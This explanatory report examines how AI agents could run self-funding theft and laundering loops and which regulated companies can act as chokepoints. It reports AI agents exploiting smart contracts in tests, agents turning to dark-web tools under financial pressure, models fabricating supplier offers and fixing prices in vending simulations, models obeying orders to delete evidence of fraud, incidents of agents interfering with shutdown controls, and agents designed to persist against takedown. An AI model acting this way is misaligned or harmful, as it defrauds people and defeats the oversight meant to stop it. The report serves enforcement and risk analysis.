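# Where Automated Financial Crime Still Depends on Regulated Companies

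## What is an illicit financial loop, and what makes a company a chokepoint in it?

An illicit financial loop is the cycle in which an operation obtains money by crime, moves and hides it, and spends some of it to keep going. Until recently, every loop needed people to carry the cash, open accounts or collect the profit, and the police could look for them. AI agents can now do part of this work. These are programs built on an AI model that plan and carry out many steps towards a goal, using tools such as browsers, code and payment accounts. They can hold and send money and pay for the computers they run on, so a theft or fraud could in principle continue with no person taking part.

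An automated illicit financial loop would still need companies. The money sits in a token that a company issued, or passes through an exchange or a bank. The software runs on a machine that somebody owns, and the AI model usually runs on its provider's servers. Governments can license these companies, inspect them and give them orders, so enforcement depends heavily on what each company can notice and how much it can stop.

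### From money laundering to a loop

The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) describes money laundering as the processing of criminal proceeds to disguise their illegal origin. It estimates that 2 to 5% of world output, or $800 billion to $2 trillion, is laundered each year, but acknowledges that nobody can measure the amount well. UNODC teaching material divides the process into three stages. Placement separates the funds from direct association with the crime, for instance by paying drug cash into a bank. Layering disguises the trail, often through a string of transfers. Integration returns the money to the criminal from what looks like a legitimate source.

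In practice, a single scheme can combine placement and layering. In a UNODC example, money mules (people who lend out their bank accounts) deposit drug cash in small amounts, then transfer it to a shell company as payment for services.

The three stages describe a drug dealer turning banknotes into a house better than they describe a program holding stolen crypto-tokens. The program's money is digital from the start, so there is little to place, and the program has to spend some of it on the means of getting more. Six steps fit this case better: obtain money, hold it, move it, convert it, spend part of it on computing and AI models, and repeat.

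The running example is an invented operation that holds 100,000 dollars' worth of stolen USDT, a token that the company Tether issues and aims to keep at one US dollar. The operation rents one server for 200 dollars a month and pays 1,800 dollars a month for access to an AI model.

| Step | What the operation does | Companies that may be in a position to act |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain | Steals 100,000 USDT | The victim's exchange or wallet provider |
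| Hold | Keeps the tokens at an address it controls | Tether |
| Move | Sends them on to other addresses | Tether; any exchange that receives them |
| Convert | Swaps some for dollars or another crypto-asset | Exchanges, banks |
| Spend | Pays 2,000 dollars a month in bills | The hosting company, the model provider, the payment firm |
| Repeat | Looks for the next victim | The hosting company, the model provider |

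Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, gave the condition under which an agent can pay its own way. Its expected revenue over a period must at least equal its operating costs over the same period:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

The costs are, in order, running the model, outside tools, cloud rental, transaction fees, and the waste from failed attempts. Qu and colleagues had mostly lawful income in mind, such as freelance work and trading, and in April 2026 they saw limited evidence that agents could earn enough over long periods. Theft makes the condition much easier to meet. At 2,000 dollars a month, the 100,000 dollars in the running example would last 50 months with no further income. If a company seized half the money, the operation would still have 25 months to find another victim.

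### Ledgers, tokens and the people who must check customers

A blockchain is a ledger copied across thousands of independent computers, so no single party can rewrite old entries or easily refuse new ones. Anyone can read every transfer on a public blockchain, but the entries show addresses instead of names.

A wallet holds the cryptographic keys that control the tokens at an address, and whoever has the keys can spend the tokens. With a hosted wallet, a company keeps the keys on the customer's behalf. With an unhosted wallet, only the owner has them. Qu and colleagues stress that nobody can disable an unhosted wallet at the level of the blockchain itself. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) argues that a wallet lets an agent trade and pay without a person approving each step, but makes the agent no harder to shut down. These claims are compatible because the issuer of a token may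 be able to freeze what is in the wallet, and a hosting company can switch off the software that uses it.

Stablecoins are tokens meant to keep a fixed value, usually one dollar. According to FATF's *Targeted Report on Stablecoins and Unhosted Wallets* (2026), 259 of them were in circulation in mid-2025, and their total value reached 316 billion dollars that October. Coins backed by ordinary currency made up 95% of the value. In the primary market, an issuer sells new coins mainly to exchanges and institutions, whose identity it checks. The coins then pass from holder to holder in the secondary market, where the issuer has no customer relationship with most of the people involved but can often freeze an address, which stops it from moving its coins. Criminals like stablecoins for the same reasons other users do, because the price holds steady and buyers are easy to find. Chainalysis, a company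 that traces blockchain payments, estimated that stablecoins made up 84% of the 154 billion dollars of illicit crypto transactions in 2025.

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is the intergovernmental body that sets global standards against money laundering, which governments write into their own laws. One of the oldest duties is the know-your-customer (KYC) check, which requires a bank to identify its customers from reliable and independent documents or data. FATF extended such duties to virtual asset service providers (VASPs), its term for exchanges, custodians and similar crypto businesses, which countries must license or register and supervise. Because these duties fall on intermediaries, nobody has to check the parties or report suspicious activity when one unhosted wallet pays another directly.

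### What "no human in the loop" can mean

AI agents vary widely in autonomy. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) ranks them on five levels by the role left to the user. At the lowest level, the user directs every action. At the fourth, the agent asks only for approval of risky steps. At the fifth, the user is an observer who can only read the activity log and press an emergency off switch. For agents that handle money, the usual test of autonomy is whether a person approves each payment. *SoK* (2026), a survey on the security of agents that buy and sell, counts a system as an autonomous financial agent only if it holds assets or payment credentials and carries out transactions without a person approving each one. This definition excludes trading bots that follow fixed rules and chatbots that only give advice.

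These scales measure how closely someone supervises the work. For law enforcement, it matters more whether someone wanted the crime, profits from it and could end it.

In the most ordinary case, a person sets a criminal goal, launches the software and collects the money. FATF's *Horizon Scan* on AI (2025) lists "fully automated laundering pipelines operated by AI agents" as a potential risk, but people remain in charge in the scenarios it describes, such as a professional launderer who builds and runs the agents. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) describes a less clear case, in which a user tells an agent to make lots of money and the agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme. The user set the goal and may well receive the profit, but did not intend the crime.

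The far end of the range is software that nobody directs any longer. Hu and Fangting (2026), in *Agent Inheritance Protocol*, imagined agents that outlive their owners because the owner dies, loses the keys, or belongs to an online collective that drifts apart. They argue that such an agent can go bankrupt but cannot die, because it halts when its wallet cannot pay for the next transaction and restarts if anyone adds money. The work is design fiction about an imaginary technical standard from 2035, but it draws on a real project, Spore.fun, whose agents have held their own wallets since 2024. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Europol Warns of “Shadow Alliance” Between States and Criminals*, Europol, the EU's police agency, thinks fully autonomous AI could one day lead to "entirely AI-controlled criminal networks".

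The difference affects which companies the loop has to use. A person behind the operation will want to spend the profit, which at some point usually means converting crypto into ordinary money through an exchange or a broker. Ownerless software only needs enough to cover 2,000 dollars a month, and if its suppliers take crypto, it may never use a bank. But nobody is left to repair it when a supplier closes its account.

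### Chokepoints

The idea that a company can be used to influence a whole network comes from the study of international politics. In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Farrell and Newman (2019) observe that networks tend to grow lopsided. A newcomer to a payment or communications network gains most by connecting to whoever already has the most connections, so a few hubs end up carrying most of the traffic and become hard to leave unless everyone else leaves too. Businesses build these hubs for efficiency, but states with authority over them can learn from the traffic, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, and shut others out, which they call the chokepoint effect.

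Their main example is SWIFT, the messaging service banks use to send each other instructions for international payments. It linked about 500 firms in 1977 and some 11,000 institutions by 2016. According to Lawfare, American agencies used SWIFT data after the attacks of September 2001 to find the funders of terrorist groups, and in 2012 the United States and Europe pressed SWIFT into cutting off Iranian banks.

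Farrell and Newman add that a state can use a hub as a chokepoint only if it has jurisdiction over the hub and domestic institutions that permit the action. On the internet, they argue, the United States had the legal means to collect information from the big hubs but lacked the means to order other countries off the network. They also exclude markets in which many suppliers sell the same commodity and no shared network is necessary. This matters for any attempt to use hosting companies the way governments used SWIFT, because a rented server is much closer to a commodity than access to the world's interbank messaging system is.

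A chokepoint in an illicit loop is a company or service that the loop has to use, or can avoid only with added expense or difficulty, and that a government can compel to act. A large exchange in a country that does not regulate exchanges is not a chokepoint, because no government can compel it to act. A well-regulated exchange with fifty lax competitors is not one either, because the loop can easily run through a competitor instead.

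Denton, in *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog that gives the author's own views, argues that financial chokepoints could help govern AI agents. The argument builds on *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), which argues that computing power is a good means of governing AI development because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain. Denton applies these four properties to money. Payments can be counted, and they run through a small number of banks, card networks and messaging services, which can see and refuse them. Anti-money-laundering rules already depend on this, and they work even though some illicit payments get through. Denton writes that enforcement "need not be perfect", only centralised enough to put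 friction on unwanted behaviour. Withdrawing an agent's financial access could serve as a reversible kill switch. Denton expects crypto to weaken the argument without defeating it, because exchanges that convert crypto to ordinary money would remain chokepoints and stablecoin issuers would probably become new ones.

The four properties apply unevenly to crypto. Amounts are still countable because the ledger is public. Detection is harder because an address has no name on it. Exclusion depends on the token, because some issuers can freeze an address and some tokens have no freeze function. Concentration holds for the issuers of the largest stablecoins but not for direct payments between unhosted wallets. Denton claims that an AI system without financial access "cannot act at a meaningful scale", which is plausible for a business with suppliers and staff. But the running example needs 2,000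 dollars a month, and friction that would cripple a large enterprise may hardly slow it.

### Four tests of leverage

Enforcement leverage is the share of the loop that a chokepoint can actually stop. Four questions settle most of it.

Reach is whether the loop has to pass through the company at all. FATF points out that stablecoin holders can get ordinary money without the issuer's official redemption service, because unlicensed brokers and person-to-person platforms will also exchange the coins. But every USDT transfer runs on Tether's own code, so Tether has reach over USDT wherever the owner is and whichever exchange the owner avoids.

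Visibility is whether the company can tell that something is wrong. An issuer can see every transfer of its coin on the blockchain without knowing who is behind the addresses. An exchange has its customers' names and documents, and it alone can see the transfers between them, which it usually records only in its internal books.

The test of speed is whether a company can act before the money has moved on. In February 2025 North Korean hackers stole nearly 1.46 billion dollars in crypto and, according to FATF, laundered it through services that included more than 125,000 wallets. TRM Labs' *Autonomous AI Agents and Financial Crime* counts 2.87 billion dollars stolen in nearly 150 hacks during 2025, and reports that in the largest of them, how fast the thieves moved the money strongly affected how much investigators could recover. TRM sells tracing software and has an interest in this claim,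 but it is hard to doubt. Denton's four properties leave speed out, though it may be the test companies fail most often when software can move funds at any hour.

Substitution is how easily the operation can go elsewhere. After USDT was frozen at addresses linked to Iran's Revolutionary Guard in mid-2025, FATF warned that sanctioned Iranian entities may move towards coins such as DAI that have no freeze function. Qu and colleagues apply the same idea to hosting, where an agent that copies itself to new servers persists when it starts new copies faster than companies take them down.

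The share of criminal money a company stops is the product of its scores on the first three tests. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 80% of the criminal money has to pass through a company (reach 0.8), the company recognises a quarter of what passes (detection 0.25), and it acts in time on half of what it recognises (timely action 0.5). Of every 100 dollars of criminal money, 80 reach the company, which recognises 20 and stops 10.

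0.8 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.10

A company can score well on one test and still stop very little. Raising reach to 1.0 would lift the result only from 10% to 12.5%, while doubling detection would lift it to 20%. In the running example, all the money sits at a single address, so 10% is better read as a one-in-ten chance of losing everything than as a loss of 10,000 dollars.

Substitution then lowers the figure in one of two ways. Criminals who expect freezes may choose another token beforehand, which cuts the company's reach. If reach falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the company stops about 6% instead of 10%. Otherwise, the operation may recover afterwards. Frozen tokens stay frozen, but a customer whose server account is closed can rent another. If four in ten closed accounts reopen elsewhere, the figure also falls from 10% to 6%.

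Repeated payments raise the chance of discovery. The operation in the running example has to pay its hosting company every month. If each month carried an independent 10% chance of discovery, the chance of getting through a year would be 0.9 to the twelfth power, or about 28%. The real chance is probably higher because the months aren't independent. A hosting company that saw nothing odd about the account in January will probably see nothing odd in February, for the same reasons.

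## How much of a financial crime can AI agents already carry out alone?

AI agents have already done most of the technical work in several real thefts of company data, and chatbots have handled most of the conversations in at least one large fraud. No known case involves software completing the whole cycle alone, from stealing and hiding money to paying its own bills with it and finding the next victim. Most of the steps that still need people come after the theft, when someone has to collect the money and convert it into a form they can spend.

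The evidence comes from crimes that companies and investigators uncovered, simulations, and arguments about what agents could do. The table sorts the main findings into these three groups.

| Step | Seen in real crimes | Seen only in experiments | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain | Agents break into companies; chatbots talk to fraud victims | Agents empty flawed financial programs on a blockchain | Agents organise a crime nobody asked for |
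| Hold and move | Ordinary scripts move the money, with no confirmed AI agent | | Agents split and route payments for terrorist groups |
| Convert | AI forges the identity papers that people use to open accounts | | Agents cash out with no human help |
| Spend | Attackers run AI models on stolen access | A self-spreading program runs its AI model on the machines it infects | Software pays all its own bills from crime |
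| Repeat | Agents keep working while their operators are away | Loss-making agent-run firms turn to harmful tools | A lawful agent drifts into crime to stay solvent |

### Theft and fraud in real cases

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals the company caught using its Claude models, and covers December 2025 to August 2026. In most of the hacking operations it describes, AI agents carried out or coordinated the attack, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had stolen. One suspected affiliate of ShinyHunters, a group that steals company data and demands payment for not publishing it, collected more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours. Agents did nearly all the work. Anthropic chose these cases because they were notable, so they show how far criminals have got rather than how criminals typically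 use AI.

Criminals still have to turn stolen data into money, and the most autonomous known attack failed at that step. In July 2026 the security company Sysdig disclosed JadePuffer, which it described as the first fully agentic ransomware. Ransomware is software that locks a victim's files and demands payment to unlock them. According to TRM Labs' *The 2026 AI-in-Crime Adoption Index* (2026), once the attack was under way, an AI agent explored the network, stole passwords and encrypted the files without a person directing the technical steps. But the victim had no reliable way to pay, because nobody had set up the negotiation and payment channels that human gangs usually prepare while they break in.

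Fraud avoids this problem because the victims send the money themselves. In April 2026 Anthropic found a China-based studio using Claude to run more than 20 dating apps, which the studio advertised as fully human. Over two weeks, some 4,700 AI personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people, who bought in-app coins to keep chatting. About one profile in four belonged to a real person, whom the studio paid per message and per video call, partly because the chatbot could not make live calls. These workers kept suspicious users from leaving. The AI replaced most of the staff, but people still owned the studio and held its payment accounts.

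The dating apps also show how little an AI model may be able to tell about the business using it. The studio's instructions to Claude read like those for an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed the business behind the apps. In a few of the exchanges Anthropic sampled, the model's reasoning noted that the user was ill or in distress, but the model stayed in character.

### Measuring how far criminals have adopted AI

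TRM Labs' index of AI adoption in crypto crime stands at 54 out of 100 for 2026, up from about 28 in 2024. The index covers scams, hacking, ransomware and drug markets, and TRM scores each from 0 to 100 on three components. Prevalence is the share of known activity with some connection to AI. Lifecycle breadth is the number of stages, from choosing victims to cashing out, in which criminals use AI. Sophistication ranges from simple AI-written text to autonomous systems. TRM combines the weighted components into a score for each crime. Only scams reach the top band, which TRM labels "mature".

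A score of 54 does not mean that AI plays a part in 54% of crypto crime. Suppose, with invented scores and equal weights, that a crime gets 10 for prevalence, 80 for breadth and 72 for sophistication:

(10 + 80 + 72) / 3 = 54

AI would be rare in this crime, yet the score would match the overall index. The rise since 2024 could therefore reflect a few advanced cases as easily as widespread use. TRM also relies on its own experts' judgement where it cannot measure AI use directly. It sells tracing tools, which customers might buy if the index rises.

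The share of scam reports involving AI has grown about thirteenfold since 2022, and many victims never learn that AI was involved. TRM reports a 400-fold jump in AI-scam losses between the first two quarters of 2026, but this figure is less informative. TRM warns that it rests on a very small base and one unusually large report.

FATF, the global standard-setter, puts much less emphasis on AI. The key findings of its July update on crypto regulation (FATF, 2026) describe scam centres with links to organised crime, North Korean theft, sanctions evasion and cross-border laundering. They list stablecoins, unhosted wallets, offshore exchanges and informal brokers as continuing risks, but not AI. The update mainly assesses how well countries regulate crypto businesses, so its key findings are a poor guide to how often criminals use AI. But they suggest that supervisors still see organised groups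 as their main problem.

### Stealing from programs that hold money

Crypto allows a cleaner test of theft by software because some of the money is held in smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that pay out funds according to their code. A flaw in the code can let a stranger withdraw other people's money without deceiving an employee or collecting a ransom.

In December 2025, Xiao, Killian and colleagues, working in research programmes connected with Anthropic, tested whether AI agents could find and exploit flaws in smart contracts. They collected 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025 and recreated each one on a private copy of its blockchain. Each agent had an hour per attempt and succeeded only if it ended with more money than it started with. Across eight attempts per contract, ten models together succeeded on 207 contracts and took $550 million in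 simulated money.

Some of these thefts became public before the models finished training, so the models might have remembered how they were done. Xiao and colleagues therefore looked separately at contracts robbed after each model's training data ended. Three models together succeeded on 19 of them (56%), for up to $4.6 million. Two contracts accounted for 92% of that value. The agents started every test with a million units of the blockchain's own currency, which a real thief would have to own or borrow.

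Every contract in that test had a flaw, but a thief would first have to find the flawed ones. So the team also ran two models on 2,849 recent contracts with no known weakness. Each model found two new flaws, worth $3,694 in simulation. Running the cheaper model, GPT-5, on all the contracts cost $3,476, which would have left a profit of $218.

The contracts had appeared over six months, so a thief could not make the same profit every day. Over that period, the profit comes to about 36 dollars a month, not enough to pay for the 200-dollar server in the running example. A wider search might have earned more, since the team looked only at contracts on a single blockchain that met certain conditions. Rivals were also looking, and four days after the agents found one of the flaws, a real attacker used it to take about 1,000 dollars.

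Models have improved a lot since. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) tested Anthropic's models on 12 contracts that thieves had robbed after the start of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release, exploited all 12 and took 35 million simulated dollars, about 15 million more than the next-best model. The amount the best models could take was doubling roughly every three weeks. However, the test used only contracts with known flaws, so it measures how well a model robs a vulnerable target, not how much it would earn today if it had to search for targets.

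The timing of the returns matters as much as the average. A business with monthly bills could survive on one large theft a year only if it had enough money to cover the months in between. The operation in the running example would have enough, because its stolen 100,000 dollars would cover 50 months of costs while it searched.

TRM Labs counted 201 crypto hacks in the first half of 2026, up from 83 a year earlier. Much of the increase came from attacks on flawed code, which AI has made easier. But about 4% of the hacks accounted for three-quarters of the losses, and most of those hacks began with stolen keys or passwords. North Korean hackers took about $600 million, nearly all in two operations that depended on deceiving people. TRM found no evidence that AI had written the code used in the year's largest thefts.

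### Would an agent turn to crime without being told to?

In the smart-contract tests, the researchers told the agents to steal. *Claude Coke* (Hollbeck, Peters et al., 2026), a position paper from ETH Zurich at the AI conference NeurIPS, examines what agents do when their owners only tell them to make money. The team put agents in charge of simulated small businesses and studied them in three phases.

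The first phase was a supply chain in which agent-run firms traded with one another. Ordinary coordination failures pushed many of them into losses, and bankruptcies were common. The second phase tested which tools a loss-making agent would use to recover the money. Financial pressure changed what the agents chose and how often, and they often chose harmful ways out, including dealings on the dark web. In the third phase, agents used a web browser to complete purchases at a simulated checkout whose design hid that the transaction was illicit. The experiments included 58 runs and about 53,000 decisions. Hollbeck and colleagues repeated them in December 2026 with 16 newer models, two of which had their files altered to stop them refusing requests.

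These results show how agents tended to behave in simulations where harmful tools were within reach and using one took a single command. An agent in the real world would have to find an illegal market, persuade somebody there to deal with it and get paid. The checkout phase raises a different worry, because an agent can complete an illegal purchase when nothing on the page shows that it is illegal, and training a model to refuse crime does little good if it cannot recognise the crime.

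Models have also behaved dishonestly in other simulations. The safety company Andon Labs has models run a vending-machine business for a simulated year, and Harvard Business School researchers have used the same format to test 20 commercial models (Harvard, 2026). TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that, in one vending-machine test, Claude Opus 5 finished with a record average balance of 11,182 dollars and fabricated price offers from suppliers. Andon Labs' conference slides, published by AI Engineer (2026), list price-fixing, false statements about refunds and threats of a price war among the behaviours it has seen.

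The slides also show that Claude Fable 5 at one point justified not paying by saying that its customers were simulated. This is a reason for caution, because a model that recognises a test may behave worse than it would with real customers, or better if it expects someone to grade its honesty.

AI agents may be more likely to follow an order to hide a crime than to come up with one themselves. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) tested models as an AI agent working for a fictional bank, with instructions to protect the firm's profits. The chief executive asks the agent to delete messages that point to fraud and to violence against an employee. Most of the models obeyed, some while acknowledging the possible crime in their reasoning, and a few always refused. For a criminal who wants help, an agent's willingness to obey matters more than whether it would think of the crime itself.

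There is little evidence from outside the laboratory. *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time* (Mawson, 2026) reports that the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database lists 30 incidents with autonomous agents since 2022, including unauthorised deletions, intrusions, financial transactions and interference with shutdown controls. None of the cases that Mawson describes involves an agent stealing money to keep itself running. That possibility remains hypothetical. Qu and colleagues make the clearest argument for it, which is that a self-funding agent that starts out lawful may drift into crime if crime keeps paying better. They expect good training to make this less likely but not to rule it out. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes a hypothetical share-trading agent that turns to insider dealing because its owner asked for profit.

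### Moving the money

AI has changed the laundering of stolen crypto much less than it has changed the theft. TRM Labs has not seen ransomware gangs use AI to move their proceeds across blockchains, and it found no evidence that drug markets use it for laundering. It says this is because criminals had already automated the work with ordinary software. Swapping tokens and forwarding them to the next address requires no judgment, and a script makes fewer mistakes at it than an AI model would.

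TRM's finding runs against its commercial interest, since more AI launderers would bring more business to a company that traces payments. But a public ledger records which address sent the money and contains little evidence of whether a script, an agent or a person triggered the transfer, so an investigator who looks only at the blockchain could easily miss an agent.

The same difficulty undermines a claim about terrorist financing. In *Agentic Smurfing*, published by the Global Network on Extremism and Technology (GNET), Alexe (2026) argues that Islamic State's Khorasan branch and fundraisers with links to Hamas have turned to the kind of automated laundering that autonomous agents make possible. Smurfing is the old practice of splitting a large sum into many small payments to avoid attention, and Alexe worries that an agent could do it faster and across more blockchains than people can.

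Much of the evidence describes what agents could do, and the observed transfers do not fit that description well. Alexe describes agents splitting donations into payments of 500 dollars or less, but the Khorasan transactions cited range from 100 to 15,000 dollars. One person with a phone could manage them, since they number only in the hundreds over a year. Alexe also expects agents to use each address once and discard it, but American investigators traced the Hamas-linked money through 17 addresses that the fundraisers had shared in group chats.

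Alexe also attributes the shift to automation to a crackdown on crypto-mixing services in December 2025, but most of the example transfers came earlier. Fast movement between blockchains is better evidence of automation, though an ordinary script would explain it as well as an agent would. Alexe identifies no agent, no seized software and no suspect who describes using an agent. Both groups may well use AI for laundering one day, and one already uses it for propaganda, but for now the claim that they use autonomous agents to move money is conjecture.

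Alexe's account of the last step is more solid. The money reaches the fighters as cash through unlicensed brokers, who exchange crypto outside the regulated system. TRM Labs likewise says the bottleneck for ransomware gangs is converting crypto into ordinary money. AI helps them there mainly by forging identity documents and faking the video checks that exchanges use to confirm a customer is real. The gangs still make the transfers with older tools.

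### Paying for the next round

To keep running, an operation has to pay for computers and AI models or get them without paying. Anthropic has found attackers who stole access keys from its customers and ran their own work on the victims' accounts. ShinyHunters affiliates used one stolen key for about three weeks, and a lone activist ran a campaign for a month entirely on stolen keys. For the operation in the running example, a steady supply of stolen keys would remove the 1,800-dollar monthly bill for the model, which is 90% of its costs. The operation would still depend on the provider's servers to run the model, and each key would stop working once its owner or the provider noticed the theft.

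In the newsletter *Import AI*, Clark describes a laboratory prototype of a program that uses an AI model to spread between computers, built by researchers from the University of Toronto, the University of Cambridge and other institutions. It runs open-weight models, which anyone can download, on the graphics processors of the machines it infects, so it would not have to pay a hosting company or a model provider. It would need a constant supply of infected computers with powerful enough processors, and their owners could switch them off. The prototype spread and ran itself, but that does not show it could make money.

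Agents can also keep a criminal project going when no one is supervising them. Anthropic describes a group of Chinese-speaking hackers whose agents saved target lists and stolen passwords from one session to the next and continued their research while the hackers were away. The hackers chose the goals and returned to use the results. The operation was espionage, so the agents did not have to earn money to cover its costs.

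Many people expect crypto wallets to make agents fully independent. In June 2026 the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group that spans several universities, warned of "unstoppable autonomous agents". The University of Bern, which took part in IC3's survey of AI and crypto, also wrote in a summary that trading agents might collude with one another. Yet IC3 concluded in the same survey that a wallet makes an agent no harder to shut down. The warning makes sense only for an agent that also has computers nobody can switch off and a model nobody can withdraw. A wallet doesn't provide these, but an agent can use one to buy them if somebody is willing to sell.

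Many projects that advertise autonomous agents may not have them. A separate IC3 paper covered more than 1,900 crypto projects that present themselves as AI-agent platforms. The Defiant's *IC3 Paper Finds Most AI Agent Platforms Show No Evidence* reports that most showed no clear evidence of agents trading on their own, although the projects' tokens had a combined value of over $3 billion. Holders of those tokens lost a combined $191.7 million, while the top 1% captured 81.4% of the gains. Some of the projects may use agents in ways that leave no clear trace on a blockchain, but the findings are still a reason to distrust marketing as evidence of what criminals could buy.

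### The people who are still involved

In every well-documented crime above, a person set the goal. Hackers chose the companies, the studio's owners designed the dating apps, and someone created JadePuffer, although no one directed its technical steps. A goal can be very brief, and one person can now supervise work that used to take a team, which leaves the police with fewer suspects and fewer accomplices who might talk.

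Automated financial crime still uses people who lend their identities. AI-made documents can replace some money mules, but TRM Labs still describes the mule networks that help convert funds into ordinary money as a bottleneck. The dating-app studio similarly paid people to appear live on video calls, even though chatbots did most of the talking.

Cash brokers are harder to replace with software because they hand over banknotes or arrange bank transfers, and somebody has to have the notes or the account. Brokers also take a share of the money and learn something about their customers. The groups in Alexe's examples moved money quickly across several blockchains but still had to find a cash broker.

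The beneficiary is the person who ends up with the money. Because they expect to be paid, they make sure that payment is possible, choose a currency the victim can obtain, and notice when the money does not arrive. In JadePuffer, nobody did this work, and the agent encrypted the victim's files without a reliable way to collect a ransom.

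## How well do banks and crypto exchanges guard the way in and out of ordinary money?

Banks and crypto exchanges can easily refuse customers who appear on a sanctions list and money that investigators have already traced to a crime. They find it much harder to notice when an account is controlled by a program or by someone other than the named holder. Criminals can also avoid the checks by using an offshore exchange or an unlicensed broker. Even so, a large share of the crypto that investigators link to scams, drug trafficking and terrorism passes through a few big exchanges.

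An on-ramp turns ordinary money into crypto-assets, and an off-ramp turns them back. Large exchanges offer both, and customers usually deposit and withdraw ordinary money through a bank. The off-ramp matters more for the operation in the running example, because its stolen $100,000 is already in crypto.

### What an exchange checks

Suppose the operation's owner tries to sell 10,000 of the stolen USDT at a licensed exchange and have the dollars sent to a bank account. The exchange first asks for a name, an address and an identity document, and often for a live video to compare with the photo on the document. It then checks the name against government sanctions lists, and also checks crypto addresses, which some governments list too.

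When the tokens arrive, tracing software follows them back through the public ledger to see whether they came from an address known to be linked to crime. The check is only as reliable as the list of known addresses. BlockSec, a company that keeps such a list, acknowledges in its *2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) that some illicit addresses go unidentified or are labeled late. Tokens that reach an exchange an hour after they are stolen may look clean because the victim has not noticed the theft yet.

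If the tokens come from another exchange, FATF's travel rule applies. It requires companies to collect, keep and pass on the sender's and receiver's details whenever they transfer crypto for a customer, as banks already do for ordinary payments. If the tokens come from an unhosted wallet, there is no company on the sending side to supply a name, so the exchange has to rely on the tracing software and on what its customer says.

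The exchange keeps monitoring the account afterwards. If a payment does not fit what the exchange knows about the customer, it files a suspicious activity report with the country's financial intelligence unit, the agency that collects and analyses these reports. It may also place a hold on the account, which stops withdrawals while staff ask where the money came from. The bank that receives the dollars runs similar checks.

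Banks and exchanges open accounts for people and companies, so software always has to use somebody's name to get one. The table shows how far a program might get without help, and how a false or borrowed identity would change that.

| Check | A program with no identity to offer | The same program with a false or borrowed identity |
|---|---|---|
| Identity check | Stops here | May pass, especially if a real person lends documents and appears on video |
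| Sanctions screening | Passes unless its crypto address is on a list | Passes unless the name or the address is on a list |
| Tracing of incoming funds | Fails if the funds already have a criminal label | Fails in the same way, since the name makes no difference |
| Travel rule | No verified name to send | Sends a name that points to the wrong person |
| Monitoring and reports | Constant or very regular activity may stand out | May stand out more, if a student's account starts moving large sums |
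| Account hold | Can write a plausible answer but may lack proof | Depends on whether the lender will help |

FATF's *Understanding and Mitigating the Risks of Offshore Virtual Asset Service Providers* (2026) describes an unlicensed offshore exchange that opened an account at a licensed Estonian exchange by posing as a private individual. The Estonian exchange treated it and several similar clients as ordinary customers, even though their accounts traded very frequently and at repetitive intervals, and their email addresses contained the name of an automated trading platform. Estonia's financial intelligence unit worked out what was happening from evidence the Estonian exchange already had, and the exchange later lost its licence.

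### The cost of false alarms

Many honest customers use trading software, so automated trading does not prove a crime. Most other warning signs also show up among honest customers. Because criminals are rare among an exchange's customers, even an accurate check will flag many more honest people than launderers.

In an invented example, an exchange has a million customers, 1,000 of whom are laundering money, and its monitoring catches 90% of the launderers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. The exchange would flag 900 launderers and 9,990 honest customers, so about 92% of the people flagged would be honest. Cutting the false alarms to a tenth would still leave 999 honest customers flagged, slightly more than half of everyone flagged.

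How an exchange treats honest customers who look suspicious depends on how much it spends on finding out who they are. Closing an honest customer's account costs the exchange a little business, while keeping a launderer can bring a large fine, so it has a reason to close doubtful accounts without looking closely. The customer may never find out why, because many countries forbid companies to tell customers they have reported them. Someone whose bank closes their account may be unable to receive wages or pay rent. Strict identity checks also exclude people who have no passport or fixed address, including many refugees, although they may be no more likely than anyone else to launder money.

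Suspicious activity reports also give a partial picture of crime. Luxembourg's financial intelligence unit, the CRF, analysed reports about crypto in *Crypto asset misuse in financial crime* (2026). Many of the reports with enough information about the source of the money pointed to scams and other fraud. Personal accounts at exchanges also came up often, but the CRF attributes this to crypto companies having filed most of the reports. Exchanges report on their own customers, so their reports miss people who don't use exchanges.

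### False and borrowed identities

Criminals can get past an identity check without using their own name by inventing a person or using a real one. AI has made inventing a person easier, because it can produce convincing documents, faces and video.

FATF said in July 2026 that the misuse of AI in crypto crime was growing at scale, and mentioned deepfakes (realistic fake video, images or audio) and synthetic identities (invented people, often built from a mix of real and false details). It wants supervisors to consider whether companies can detect them. The deepfake case in FATF's full update targeted job applicants rather than an exchange's identity check. Attackers used invented profiles and deepfake video interviews to pose as employers, then stole more than a million dollars by persuading applicants to install harmful software or give access to their wallets.

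TRM Labs found more direct evidence in the forged documents and faked video checks among ransomware gangs. This shows that criminals try to open accounts with AI-made identities, but not how often they succeed. Good figures will be hard to get, because an exchange knows only about the fakes it rejected.

Criminals can borrow a real person's identity without any new technology. A money mule has a genuine passport and face, and can answer a video call. The exchange and the bank may both accept the mule for the same reasons, so two sets of checks protect less than they seem to. If each check independently caught 30% of bad accounts, the two together would catch 51%, but two companies that look at the same genuine passport will mostly make the same mistake. Using a mule also exposes the criminals, because the police can find and question a mule.

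In the best-documented failures, criminals did not need a convincing fake. From 2017 to November 2022, the exchange OKX let customers open accounts and trade without completing an identity check. Even after it began introducing checks, its staff advised American customers on how to give false information to get around its official policy of refusing them. In February 2025, OKX pleaded guilty in the United States to running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and agreed to pay more than $504 million.

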